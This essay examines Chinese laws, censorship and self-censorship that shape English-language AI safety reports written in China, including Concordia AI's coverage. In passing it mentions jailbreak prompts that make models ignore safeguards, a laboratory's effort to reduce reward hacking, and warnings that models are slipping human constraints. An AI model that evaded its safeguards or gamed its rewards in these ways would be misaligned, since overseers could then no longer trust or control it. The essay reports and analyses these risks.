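When they do publish, they must include a remedy or a way to prevent harm. The last item in the list is the only rule on vulnerabilities that deals directly with readers abroad. In 2025 a foreign ministry spokesperson defended it by saying that the rules "explicitly support" telling makers directly, including foreign ones (Insurance Journal, 2025). That is true, but a Beijing researcher can't first warn an independent safety institute in London about a vulnerability in a Chinese model, because the institute is not the model's maker.

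A company that finds a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. The rules for private researchers are less clear, as Just Security's *Empowering Security Researchers Will Improve Global Cybersecurity* explains with the case of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The Chinese researcher who found it told the vendor first, which is normal practice, and the ministry apparently learned of it about two weeks later. Anyone who reports a flaw to the ministry loses control over who learns of it. An Atlantic Council study of the ministry's database found that the ministry must share reports with the Ministry of Public Security and with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency team, through which the reports can reach organizations that carry out cyberattacks.

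The fines have risen since 2021, when an organization that wrongly published a security flaw and refused to correct itself faced a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Under Article 65 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, the authorities can impose that fine without waiting for a refusal, and can fine the organization 100,000 to 1 million yuan if it refuses or the circumstances are serious. They can also close its website or revoke its licence. Article 65 also covers improper security testing and risk assessment. The fine can reach 10 million yuan if the consequences are exceptionally severe, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions.

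The best data suggest that not every missing Chinese disclosure is due to these rules. Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) counted the flaws that Chinese researchers reported to Microsoft. From July 2020, when the rules first became publicly known, the monthly number was about 61% below what a statistical model predicted. Nearly all of the fall came from one company, Qihoo 360, whose credited reports dropped from 691 before that month to 11 after it. The US government had put Qihoo 360 on a trade restriction list in June 2020, and *Dragon Tails* considers this a likelier cause than the rules. Reports without a named source rose at about the same time, so some Chinese researchers may have kept reporting flaws but stopped taking credit.

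### Surveys for foreign clients

Chinese law can make a poll illegal even if every answer in it is harmless. The National Bureau of Statistics issued the current rules on foreign-related surveys in October 2004, replacing interim ones from 1999. *Statistics Bureau Explains Regulation of Surveys Involving Foreigners* (2004), a note from the CECC, an American congressional commission, reports that officials said the rules were meant to protect state secrets and social stability. It also mentions two provisions against surveys that violate China's policies on religion and "evil cults".

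The *Measures for the Administration of Foreign-related Investigation*, in AppInChina's English translation, cover market and social surveys commissioned from abroad. According to Hao (2023), in *How Can I Get China's Foreign-Related Survey License?*, they also cover surveys that a foreign organization helps to pay for or run. Surveys whose data or results go to foreigners are covered too. Anyone who conducts such a survey needs a licence from the statistics authorities, and each social survey also needs its own approval. The penalties are mostly administrative, such as an order to stop and a fine.

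The definition of a social survey includes interviews as well as questionnaires. Read literally, it could cover a Beijing researcher who interviews 30 AI engineers for a report commissioned in Washington. A conversation with one expert looks more like ordinary journalism or consulting, but the rules set no minimum number of interviews for a survey.

### Online content

Article 13 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids people to use networks for activities that endanger the nation's "security, reputation, or interests". It lists incitement to subversion and separatism, along with terrorism, pornography, attacks on other people's reputation and false information that disrupts the economic or social order. The law applies to anyone using a network in mainland China, so it covers an analyst who uploads an English report from Beijing to a website in Singapore. Under Article 71, other laws set the penalties,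 which range from deletion to the prison terms described above.

Article 49 requires platforms to remove and report prohibited material, and Article 69 allows fines of up to 10 million yuan if a failure to do so has exceptionally severe consequences. These provisions set no comparable fine for deleting a lawful article, so platforms have reason to be cautious. This caution affects a Chinese-language summary on a domestic platform more than an English file on a foreign server, which the authorities can block in China under Article 52 but can't delete. If a passage is missing from the Chinese version of a report, the platform may have removed it rather than the author.

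The 2025 amendment also made AI risk a somewhat safer subject. The new Article 20 commits the state to improving ethical norms for AI and to strengthening "risk monitoring and assessment". If an official is nervous about a report on dangerous models, its author can now cite national law to justify writing it.

### Six items for one report

Suppose an analyst at a small Beijing company is writing an English report on AI safety for readers abroad and has gathered six pieces of material.

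The first is a new regulation from the CAC's website, which the analyst has translated. Secrecy rules don't prevent the analyst from reporting it, because the issuing body has published the text and Article 20 of the State Secrets Law treats anything in it that was previously secret as declassified. The analyst may also point out that the regulation mentions loss of control but requires no test for it. A cautious author needs at most to keep a dated copy in case the page later disappears. The same applies to official speeches, published standards, academic papers and the safety documents that companies release. Concordia's yearly reports rely heavily on such material, so most of their contents raise no legal difficulty.

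The analyst has also seen an unpublished draft standard while sitting on a drafting committee, as Concordia's staff do. Sending the draft abroad is plainly illegal if it has a secrecy mark. If it has no mark, the legality is unclear. The draft may be a work secret, although the duty to protect work secrets seems to bind the committee's official members more than an outside expert. The committee may also have its own confidentiality terms. If a foreign client is paying for the report, the Counterespionage Law matters too, because a draft on AI security can easily be described as "related to national security". A cautious author would wait until the committee publishes a version for comment, but that version may lack some of the most interesting information, such as a test for dangerous capabilities that a company persuaded the committee to remove.

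If an employee of an AI laboratory tells an analyst that a new model failed a safety test and that the laboratory released it anyway, which law applies depends on facts the analyst may not know. At a private company, the result could be a trade secret, and passing it to foreign readers could be a crime. At a state-backed laboratory, it could be a work secret, or a state secret if the test was part of a defence project. If the employee is wrong, the company could complain that the report damaged its reputation. The employee is in more danger than the analyst, and would be easy to identify in a small safety team. A careful analyst would leave the story out or ask the laboratory for a statement it is willing to see published. If the model is public, the analyst could also run a similar test and report that result without revealing anything from inside the company.

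While testing a Chinese model, the analyst finds a flaw that its developer doesn't know about. If it is an ordinary software fault, such as one that lets a stranger read other users' conversations, the 2021 rules clearly apply. The analyst may tell the developer but nobody else abroad, probably not even a colleague in a Singapore office. It is less clear whether the rules cover a jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards, because they were written for hardware and software products and not with such prompts in mind. They were also written for products that the maker can repair, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. A cautious author would treat the jailbreak like any other flaw, tell the developer and wait. The report could still give an overall score for how often the model's safeguards failed, as Concordia's monitoring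 platform does, without printing the prompt.

The fifth item is a poll on Chinese attitudes to AI risk that a foreign foundation paid for. The law is comparatively clear that such a poll is illegal, whatever its questions, unless a licensed survey organization conducts it with official approval. The foundation's payment raises a separate problem under the Overseas NGO Law. Publishing an unlicensed poll under a Chinese name doesn't solve these problems, because the foreign money and the foreign readers remain. Analysts usually cite a survey that a Chinese university has already published instead. Its questions may not be the ones the analyst wanted to ask, and may avoid subjects that officials would not approve.

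The last item is an estimate of Chinese military spending on AI, which the analyst compiled from several hundred public procurement notices. Quoting any one notice would probably be lawful, but the total may never have been officially published. No article of the State Secrets Law forbids a private person to add up public figures, and official publication ended any secrecy the individual notices had. But defence is on the list of secret fields, Article 36 recognizes that combined data can become secret, and the court's definition of intelligence covers unpublished matters that concern national security. The secrecy department could decide after publication that the estimate was a state secret, and the analyst could then face years in prison under Article 111. No lawyer could honestly promise the analyst that the estimate is safe. Although it relies on no leaked documents or confidential sources,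 a cautious author would be more likely to drop it than anything else in the report.

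## How the limits are enforced, and why authors stop short of them

The analyst who drops that spending estimate doesn't need to be threatened. Chinese authorities punish few of the people who write about public affairs, and most writers stop well before punishment becomes likely. *Amplifying Silence* (Stern and Hassid, 2012) estimates that familiar forms of coercion, such as prison, violence and administrative penalties, affect far fewer than 1% of Chinese journalists and lawyers, and asks why the rest comply.

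The limits work largely through self-censorship, which means leaving out or softening something one believes is true, without being ordered to, for fear of punishment or loss of access. Self-censorship leaves almost no trace, so scholars study it indirectly, and they disagree about how it works and who does most of it.

### Vague rules

The best-known account is the China scholar Perry Link's 2002 essay *The Anaconda in the Chandelier*, which ChinaFile publishes online. It compares the party's censorship to a giant snake coiled in a chandelier above everyone's heads. The snake rarely moves, but the people below adjust what they say and do, and in time the adjustments feel natural to them. According to Taipei Times (2024), Link told a Taipei audience in September 2024 that the image grew out of his own unease when he talked to party officials.

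Link wrote that the Chinese party left writers and editors to judge the risk for themselves, whereas Soviet censors had handbooks that listed forbidden phrases. He thinks the party keeps its accusations vague on purpose. If the police arrest a scholar and announce exactly what she did, other scholars can compare her conduct with their own, and most will carry on. Without an explanation, they can't rule out that she was arrested for something they also do, so more of them pull back, in more parts of their work. Vagueness also helps interrogators, who can press a prisoner to confess without revealing how little they know. And it lets officials choose whom to punish, because they can use a rule against collecting "internal" documents, some of which bookshops openly sell, against almost any researcher.

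Link gives an example from 2001, when China arrested two sociologists with American ties as spies. A young professor at a university abroad then cancelled a research trip to China, although she studied the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907. She didn't think her topic would cause trouble, but she didn't know whether something else might, such as her friends or her itinerary.

The essay rests mostly on stories like this. Link had no statistics on cancelled trips, and he could vouch for only a dozen or so Chinese police warnings, all among his own friends. His claim about purpose is even harder to prove. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, interviewed people involved in censoring social media and also found great uncertainty about what the government required, especially at small sites with few official connections. But they traced part of this uncertainty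 to the government's practice of letting companies develop their own methods. They added that the uncertainty may sometimes also serve as a means of control, since a fuzzy line keeps people away more easily than a clear one.

The disagreement affects whether it is worth asking officials where the line is. There is little point if they want it to stay vague, but if the vagueness is a by-product, an official may be willing to explain the line to someone he knows and trusts.

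### Cautionary tales

People who can't ask an official what is allowed ask one another. Stern and Hassid found that Chinese lawyers and journalists pass on stories about colleagues who got into trouble, which the researchers call control parables. *Spring23-33852*, a set of university reading notes, quotes their definition: "stories about transgression that counsel caution and restrict political possibilities". Professionals often make up the explanations in these stories themselves, though an ambiguous new regulation can also prompt stories. Few appear online, because few people want to discuss a crackdown where the government is watching.

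People who tell a parable about a punishment usually have to guess its cause. The closure of Unirule, for example, could be explained in several ways. A Beijing researcher who hears that the institute was closed because of its foreign contacts will turn down an invitation to Harvard. One who hears that it was closed because its founders were liberals who attacked state ownership may accept the invitation and write about AI without worry. Both explanations fit the same facts, and neither researcher can check which is right.

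The resulting caution may have little to do with what someone says. In *Inside China's AI Ecosystem*, an earlier episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, a technology worker who had grown up in London and worked in Beijing for about five years appeared only under the pen name L-squared. The host said her opinions were not "super spicy" and that she stayed anonymous "out of an abundance of caution", given her location and job. Her sharpest remarks were that Chinese laboratories did less research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and had not committed to safety policies like those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Concordia's staff have published comparable criticism under their own names.

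### Who holds back most

In *Blurring the Lines*, Dimitar Gueorguiev, Li Shao and Charles Crabtree offer an explanation for such differences. They argue that people with links to the regime know more about what is off limits, and that people without such links have to guess, so they protect themselves by erring on the side of caution.

Three researchers combined data from earlier studies with a field experiment and an online survey experiment to study censors, journalists and ordinary internet users (Shao 2018, *Research Statement*). They found that members of the private media and people without political connections censored themselves more than their counterparts in the public sector and state-affiliated bodies (Shao, *Media Censorship*). The researchers think this helps explain why China's state-backed media remain competitive at home despite their reputation for bias.

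A study by King and colleagues seems to point the other way. When they submitted posts to Chinese social media sites, government-run sites were the most likely to hold them for review before publication, and private sites the least likely. They explain that a government employee who lets a dangerous post through can lose his job immediately, whereas officials seldom shut down a whole private site, and private sites need lively content to attract users. The evidence suggests that knowing the rules makes insiders bolder, while fear of losing their jobs makes them more careful. Which effect is stronger may depend on the decision. Holding a stranger's post for a day does a government site little harm, but a journalist who cuts her own best paragraph loses something she wanted to publish.

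Concordia's authors may be able to write closer to the limits than a new group of volunteers could, because their chief executive holds committee posts, but they also have more access to lose. A source's distance from the state is therefore a poor guide to how frank it is.

### Which criticism the censors let stand

The strongest evidence on what censors remove comes from an experiment that King and colleagues ran between April and July 2013. They opened two accounts on each of 100 Chinese social media sites, including 97 leading blog platforms, and wrote 1,200 posts by hand. Some posts were about events with what they call collective action potential, meaning protests, crowds, or people who had organized them before. These four events included a land protest in a Fujian village and a new album by the dissident artist Ai Weiwei. Other posts were about ordinary political news, such as a corruption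 policy or a proposed tax. For each event, some posts supported the government and some attacked it, and the researchers assigned them to accounts at random. They then checked from computers inside and outside China which posts disappeared.

Censors removed posts about collective action 20 to 40 percentage points more often than posts about other events. Whether a post praised or attacked the government had no detectable effect on removal, even when the post named leaders. The researchers argue that the leadership learns from open criticism which local officials are making people angry, while street protests threaten the leadership itself.

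Later work narrows this conclusion. In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) re-examined the observational study that preceded the experiment. Many of its posts had coincided with official campaigns that asked the public to criticize draft policies, and censors would naturally spare criticism that the state had requested. Gueorguiev and Malesky think this justifies a more conservative version of the original claim. The companies' own filters also provide contrary evidence. According to a summary in the research database Lantern, a 2015 study of four Chinese video platforms found that their keyword lists targeted criticism of the government and the names of current leaders as well as collective action. But keyword lists are crude, and King and colleagues found that automated review had almost no effect on which subjects the human censors eventually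 removed.

Li Shao's distinction between criticizing the government's performance and challenging the party's leading role is more useful for AI policy. In *The Dilemma of Criticism*, Shao reports a survey experiment with about 60 media professionals, a small sample. They tended to tolerate criticism of performance and block challenges to the party's role, and they were far more likely to censor a text that combined the two. An author who writes that the CAC's tests omit loss of control is criticizing performance. Adding that they omit it because a one-party state cares more about its own survival than about its citizens would also make the article a political challenge, so a cautious author would leave that explanation out.

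Censorship also varies with timing. Shao and Rongbin Han traced deletions on Tianya, then one of China's most popular online forums, and found that they rose around the annual political meetings and major party anniversaries, and during campaigns to control information. For *Delegated Censorship*, Sun and Zhao ran their own online political publication and recorded which articles vanished. They also found that scrutiny varies with the timing, as well as with the target, and that the state leaves much of the censorship to private internet companies.

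All these studies concern Chinese-language material for readers in China. An English report on model testing is very unlikely to cause a protest, so under the collective action theory censors would have little reason to object to it. But the theory doesn't cover secrecy. An author could still go to prison for disclosing a laboratory's unpublished test results, even though they couldn't start a protest.

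Evidence on writing for foreigners comes from the press. In May 2019 China blocked several influential British and American news sites. Chen and Han (2025) compared their coverage with that of outlets whose access had not changed, and found that the blocked sites became more negative about China and wrote more often about sensitive topics such as human rights. One explanation is that they censored themselves less because they had less to lose. Chen and Han also examine two others, the loss of reporting resources and a change in readership. Economic news showed no such effect. If AI safety is more like economics than human rights, access to China may distort coverage of it only slightly, except on topics that also involve human rights, such as AI surveillance.

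### The cases closest to policy research

Authors also learn from what happens to people in similar work. The best-known case among consultants in Beijing is probably that of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for prospective investors and partners. In March 2023 police raided its Beijing office and detained all five employees there, who were Chinese nationals. The firm said at the time that it had received no official legal notice of a case against it, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *US due diligence firm Mintz Group says 5 Chinese staff in Beijing* (2023).

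In July, Beijing's statistics bureau gave a partial explanation when it fined the firm about $1.5 million for "foreign-related statistical investigations" without approval, CNN (2023) reported. The authorities counted 37 such investigations between March 2019 and July 2022 and seized 5.34 million yuan in proceeds, according to The Independent's *China frees staff of US consulting firm after two years in prison*. Breaches of the survey rules normally lead to fines, so they don't explain the two years in custody.

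China freed the five Mintz employees in March 2025, while officials were trying to attract foreign investors and arranging for Xi to meet company heads (Fortune, *China frees Mintz employees as it woos top global companies*, 2025). The timing suggests that politics played a part in their release, and a researcher in Beijing could reasonably wonder whether it played a part in their arrest too.

In 2023 the authorities also raided Capvision, an expert network that connects clients with specialists for paid conversations. State media presented the raid as part of an anti-espionage crackdown on consulting firms, according to Fortune. Capvision's work was even closer to policy research, since a foreign analyst who pays a Chinese engineer to talk for an hour about AI chips is doing the same thing informally.

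Chinese data became harder to obtain the same spring. CNKI, the country's main academic database, suspended foreign subscribers' access to some collections, including dissertations and statistical yearbooks, and the financial data company Wind restricted what it offered clients abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2023 that American think-tank reports based on open Chinese sources had helped prompt the restrictions. An author in Beijing who compiles such material has to consider that a successful report may lead officials to close its sources to everyone.

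At a Washington event in December 2024, the economist Gao Shanwen said that China's true growth might have averaged about 2% over the previous two or three years, when the official figure was close to 5%. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that Xi had ordered an investigation and that the authorities had barred Gao from speaking in public over the remark. Gao had disclosed no secret and had offered the number as a guess, but he had contradicted a central official statistic in front of foreigners. AI safety has few official numbers of that importance, so a report on it can more easily avoid contradicting one.

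For technical researchers, the best-known warning is the case of Alibaba Cloud, whose engineer found Log4Shell. In December 2021 the industry ministry suspended the company for six months from a partnership that shares information on cyber threats. Chinese media reported that the ministry did so because the company had not told it about the flaw promptly. The two-day rule did not bind Alibaba, because it had not made the software. The penalty was light, but researchers still learned from it to think about the ministry first.

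The penalties in these cases range from a suspended partnership to two years in custody, and nobody could have predicted which act would bring which penalty. Most of the cases involved information reaching foreigners. None involved an AI safety group or arose because someone called a Chinese product unsafe.

### Pressure on AI companies and their staff

The authorities have taken a closer interest in AI staff since DeepSeek's models drew worldwide attention in early 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that winter that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Such an instruction reduces what foreigners hear even though it punishes nobody, because engineers say things over dinner at a conference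 that they would never put in an email.

In July 2026 a bipartisan delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, the first such trip in seven years. Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, reports that the delegates met officials, think-tank experts and business representatives, but that China's biggest technology companies declined to see them. The commission's vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, said the failure of the requests was "itself a data point".

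The refusals are hard to interpret. Analysts told Razdan that they reflected Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy. But the companies also had their own reasons to refuse, and a company lawyer in any country might have advised against the meeting. The delegation arrived while the United States was accusing the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models, and the commission was gathering material for a report to Congress on China's military and technology.

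Three months later Concordia's delegation was able to visit OpenAI in San Francisco. Concordia is a small consultancy that talks about shared risks. It has no model designs to give away, and China's leaders want a dialogue on those risks. Its staff therefore probably have more freedom to travel and speak than a DeepSeek engineer does, as long as the leaders continue to want that dialogue.

### Open subjects

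Authors in China can discuss even the most alarming topic in AI safety, the possibility that machines could escape control and destroy humanity. In November 2026 an essay from Qiushi, the party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of slipping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. An author in Beijing who makes the same argument can cite the party's journal in support.

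Western essays on the subject also circulate widely. For *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a GovAI fellow collected 61 mainland sources that discuss four of these essays. *AI 2027*, a scenario of a race to superintelligence, and *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, each drew more than 20 articles. Each probably reached over a million readers, and The Paper, a state media outlet, covered both. About 85% of the sources took no position on the essays' claims, and many summaries were faithful and respectful. All four originals appeared to be freely accessible in mainland China.

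Authors can publish safety scores, as Concordia's monitoring platform shows, and can criticize named companies for thin safety documents. They also seem able to criticize how well the regulators' tests work, as long as they keep to technical points. Such criticism falls on the tolerated side of Shao's distinction, and Concordia's remark that industry committees were neglecting frontier risk is a mild example.

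### Subjects that depend on the official line

Rivalry with the United States is a more sensitive subject. It is a central theme of all four essays in the AI Frontiers study, yet only 43% of the Chinese sources mentioned it, usually in passing. The share was 60% among sources covering *AI 2027* and 18% among those covering Amodei's essay, which names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities". Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated almost all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the party.

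The study attributes most of these changes to individual writers and editors, since the originals were available and some sources did discuss China directly. It also suggests that readers were more interested in technology than in geopolitics. That may well explain why a short summary skips the arms race, but it doesn't explain well why a nearly complete translation is missing one paragraph, since the editor had already decided that readers wanted the whole text. The study could detect such cuts because the English originals exist, whereas a report written from scratch in Beijing has no uncut version to compare it with.

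What an author can safely write on subjects like this changes with the leadership's policy. These subjects include whether China should slow its AI development if America does, and whether its companies should keep releasing open-weight models. An analyst may speak freely about a slowdown one year and have to repeat the official position the next. The same warning can also be treated as acceptable or hostile depending on who gives it and why. Officials dismissed American warnings of AI catastrophe as fearmongering in September 2026, two months before Qiushi printed a warning of its own. MERICS found that Chinese think tanks must keep to official talking points abroad, even in informal dialogues, and that their staff complain about it.

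An example in Link's essay suggests that such a change has limits. In the 1980s the party promoted *qigong*, a tradition of breathing exercises, and set up a national association for it. In the 1990s some *qigong* masters built organizations outside party control, and the state suppressed them as an "evil cult", though the exercises had not changed. AI safety now has official approval as a subject for experts, but that approval would not extend to a nationwide citizens' campaign to halt AI development, even if its leaflets quoted Qiushi.

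### Closed subjects

The party's own rule is the subject most clearly closed to authors in China. They can describe the danger that someone might use advanced AI to seize or entrench power, as long as that someone is a terrorist, a company or an unnamed state. Amodei writes that the party has a clear path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". No organization that hopes to keep its licence in Beijing could publish that as its own view. The use of AI to watch Uyghurs and other minorities is closed for much the same reason. Authors also can't call for people to gather and protest, and secrecy laws keep them from discussing military AI in detail.

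It has become harder to discuss the top leaders personally than the 2013 experiment suggests. In September 2025 an open microphone caught Xi and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law 2026) describes how Chinese platforms suppressed discussion of the remark after an initial surge. One WeChat user reported that a private joke about it never reached the colleague he sent it to. Nathan Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist who opposes the government, and the WeChat story is one person's account, but the case shows how quickly a phrase can become forbidden, since "150 years old" had been harmless the day before.

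## What the English-language reports cover and leave out

Concordia's yearly reports mostly cover subjects that authors in China can discuss openly, but they are more critical on those subjects than a reader might expect. In its 2024 report, Concordia criticized Chinese laboratories by name and said that national leaders showed little interest in frontier AI risk. The report has almost nothing on censorship, surveillance or military AI.

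The 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* gives the best evidence, because its 107 slides set out scope, methods and judgements one by one. The evidence for 2023 is the executive summary, and for 2025 and 2026 it is mainly the newsletter, along with what other writers have taken from the yearly reports. Claims about change over time are therefore weaker than claims about 2024.

### What each edition sets out to cover

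*New report on the state of AI safety in China* reprints the 2023 summary, which doesn't say what the report leaves out. Its authors called the report the first they knew of to map the whole field. The 2024 edition has chapters on the same six subjects, from regulation to public opinion, but states its limits more carefully.

In 2024, Zhou, Ng and Tse based their scope on that of the British government's AI Safety Summit. They covered the most capable general-purpose models and narrow systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. They excluded models at the level of GPT-3, an OpenAI system from 2020, and low-risk specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

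Because the report is about safety rather than security, it also leaves out the protection of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its data and the buildings where developers work. As exceptions, it does cover AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons development, and tricks that make a model misbehave.

The authors excluded lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, "to focus on non-military AI risks". That hardly explains the choice, since it only restates it. But they stated the exclusion openly near the front, where readers can allow for it.

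Another exclusion makes China look worse. Concordia's database of Chinese safety papers omits research on smaller models to keep the set clearly defined, and Concordia admitted that this leaves out many relevant papers. It would have counted them if it only wanted to impress foreigners.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* states that the newsletter will focus on "China's role in mitigating AI risks", particularly extreme ones. Later issues report on weak safeguards and missing rules, but risks that the Chinese state itself creates don't clearly fit that focus.

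### Criticism in the 2024 edition

The 2024 edition contains about 15 criticisms, meaning statements that someone has done too little, left something out or made a claim that outsiders can't check. Repeated points count once. Another reader might count a few more or fewer, but companies and laboratories would still receive the most.

| Target | Criticisms | Example of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and laboratories | 6 | "they appear to have taken little action on frontier AI safety" |
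| Ministries, regulators and standards bodies | 4 | "no concrete measures for these risks" |
| Industry associations | 3 | "their focus is primarily on content and data security" |
| Top leaders | 2 | "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues" |

The criticisms of laboratories are specific enough to check. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had announced a new training method to reduce reward hacking in its InternLM2 model. Concordia pointed out that the laboratory's technical report didn't explain how it had measured success, and that the laboratory had tested performance but not safety. Concordia was criticizing a natural partner, since the two later co-authored a risk framework.

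Zhipu AI's chief scientist had said he was working on "superalignment", research on keeping very advanced AI in line with human values, but Zhipu had published no papers on it. In the same chapter, Concordia criticized DeepSeek for its lack of concrete safety measures. DeepSeek hadn't reported testing its model's alignment against any safety benchmark. Concordia called the companies' internal ethics work "largely a black box".

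A later American count supports them. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 Chinese model releases and found that only nine had a published safety result by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. But Concordia had reached much the same conclusion from public documents more than two years earlier, so its criticism of companies wasn't token.

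Concordia also wrote frankly about the government's work. It reported that China had issued no new binding regulations on frontier AI in the previous six months and that little had emerged about how ethics reviews worked inside companies. It also noted that a CAC statement on cooperation with Africa mentioned safety only briefly.

The generative AI standard of February 2024 named frontier dangers but set no tests for them. It did set precise targets for the content of training data, requiring developers to check at least 4,000 samples and 96% of those to pass. Readers could see this contrast in Concordia's summary.

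The authors noted that one industry association under the CAC had done "unspecified" evaluation work. They were more cautious about the leadership. They observed that the premier's March 2024 work report mentioned neither large models nor artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. The public material on the premier's visit to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence referred to safety only briefly, on one of the academy's slides.

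These remarks are about neglect. The authors did not accuse any official of misusing AI or argue that a rule was wrong in principle. The deck mentions Xi Jinping only in accounts of meetings, a state visit and a briefing, and the authors did not assess his views. The criticism is therefore limited to what Li Shao calls criticism of performance, the kind that Chinese media professionals tended to tolerate.

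Sixth Tone, a state-backed English-language outlet in Shanghai, also cited Concordia's view that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research. Kwan Yee Ng told the outlet that the next step was probably "concrete action to mitigate risks". The 2024 edition reported that China's main science foundation had begun accepting applications for its first projects on aligning AI with human values. The whole programme was worth only 3 million yuan, about $400,000, and two of its six research directions were about safety.

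### Regulators in later editions and newsletters

Concordia AI has kept pointing out gaps in official policy. In 2023 it wrote that China's governance tools were "currently not used to mitigate frontier AI risks". A year later, its *AI Safety in China #17* found that the technical measures in the first national AI Safety Governance Framework "largely lack provisions targeted at these frontier risks".

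In its 2025 issue on the World AI Conference, Concordia AI reported that China's new action plan for global AI governance had detailed safety proposals, but that its implementation "remains unclear" and details of a proposed international AI organization were "still vague". *AI Safety in China #24* covered an official white paper on arms control, which warned about AI and chemicals with both civilian and military uses. Concordia pointed out that the white paper omitted other misuses of AI, including cyberattacks.

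Enforcement is a more sensitive subject than missing provisions, because it concerns what an agency does with its powers. The 2025 edition evidently discussed it, since *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how treaties might fail, draws on that edition's account of enforcement by the CAC and the science ministry. The essay uses this account to support the harsh claim that regulatory capture is "the norm rather than the exception" in China. By capture it means that regulators serve political or industry interests instead of their stated goals.

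In the essay's main example, the securities regulator blocked Ant Group's stock market listing at the last minute in 2020. Central authorities had pushed for this after Ant's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized financial regulation. Concordia didn't mention the affair when it assessed Ant's claims about ethics staff in 2024, though the affair had little to do with AI safety. The charge of capture comes from the essay, and Concordia may have described enforcement much more mildly, but it did publish material that a critic of the regulators could use.

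A newsletter from spring 2026 shows how restrained Concordia can be about a particular rule. In April the CAC and four other agencies issued the final regulation on AI companions, chatbots that offer a continuing emotional relationship. The draft had required a person to take over the conversation in emergencies, such as when a user talks of suicide. The final text requires the company to "take necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

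Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reported the change accurately and called the new duty "softer". It explained that the government had removed requirements that industry would have struggled to meet at scale, and that protection for children had become stronger. It didn't cover whether an adult in crisis would now be less safe, which one might expect a safety organization to discuss.

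The same issue covered a 90-page report on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from TC260, the standards committee. Concordia saw the report as a move "toward a more systematic approach". Near the end of the issue, in the section for its own news, Concordia announced that TC260's new AI safety working group had admitted it as a member. Readers who stop before that section won't learn of the connection.

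None of this proves that Concordia has become gentler with regulators. A newsletter item has only a few lines for analysis, while a yearly report can devote a chapter to one subject. The change from "not used" in 2023 to "unclear" and "vague" in 2025 may also reflect the documents Concordia was describing, since an action plan is vague by nature.

### Censorship inside the safety standards

Concordia's account differs most from those written abroad on the political content of China's safety standards. Concordia covered these standards in detail and said in 2024 that most of the national standard dealt with content.

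A newcomer would not learn from Concordia's slides which content the standard prohibits. The slide on the standard lists the origin and content of training data, watermarks and the safety of a model's output, and the word "censorship" does not appear in the text of the 107 slides. A foreign reader could easily assume that the prohibited content is pornography, insults and false information.

Translators at Georgetown University's CSET are much blunter. In a note to their translation of *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, they explain that the draft standard's idea of safety includes physical safety, preventing disinformation, and "censorship of content that criticizes Communist Party rule" or shows China in an unflattering light. *Translation Snapshot* (2025), CSET's overview of several such standards, concludes that they reflect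 the leadership's worry about output "that the Communist Party finds objectionable".

The difference is clearest where both sides describe what seems to be the same test. Concordia wrote in 2024 that a safety benchmark from the AI Industry Alliance dealt mainly with content and data security but also tested for two signs of machine "consciousness": a model's appeals for its own rights and hostility to humanity. CAICT, which hosts the alliance's secretariat, publishes an AI Safety Benchmark.

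*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026), an article for the American security site War on the Rocks, explains the political meaning of the same category of content. CAICT's test of "content safety" covers "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty, historical questions and major national policies. Concordia told its readers about the question of machine rights, but not that the test also checks whether a model gives the official view of history.

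In July 2026 two research groups, the Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group, published a study of the political requirements in Chinese standards for generative AI. The rights group Human Rights in China summarized it in a monthly report, HRIC (2026). The study found that officials had increasingly written political demands into these standards. Material that departs from party-approved accounts is treated as a content security risk, so developers restrict or remove it before anyone sees it.

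HRIC also ran its own small test on Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released. The model wouldn't evaluate Xi or the party, or explain what happened in China on 4 June 1989, when the army crushed the Tiananmen protests. It suggested changing the subject. It gave a direct and detailed answer when asked to evaluate Donald Trump.

Asking one model a few questions can't show how well companies apply a standard, and CSET's translators were unsure whether developers in a hurry would follow the standards at all. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* provides wider evidence, reviewing tests of leading Chinese models. The models gave refusals, evasions or official phrasing when asked about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi.

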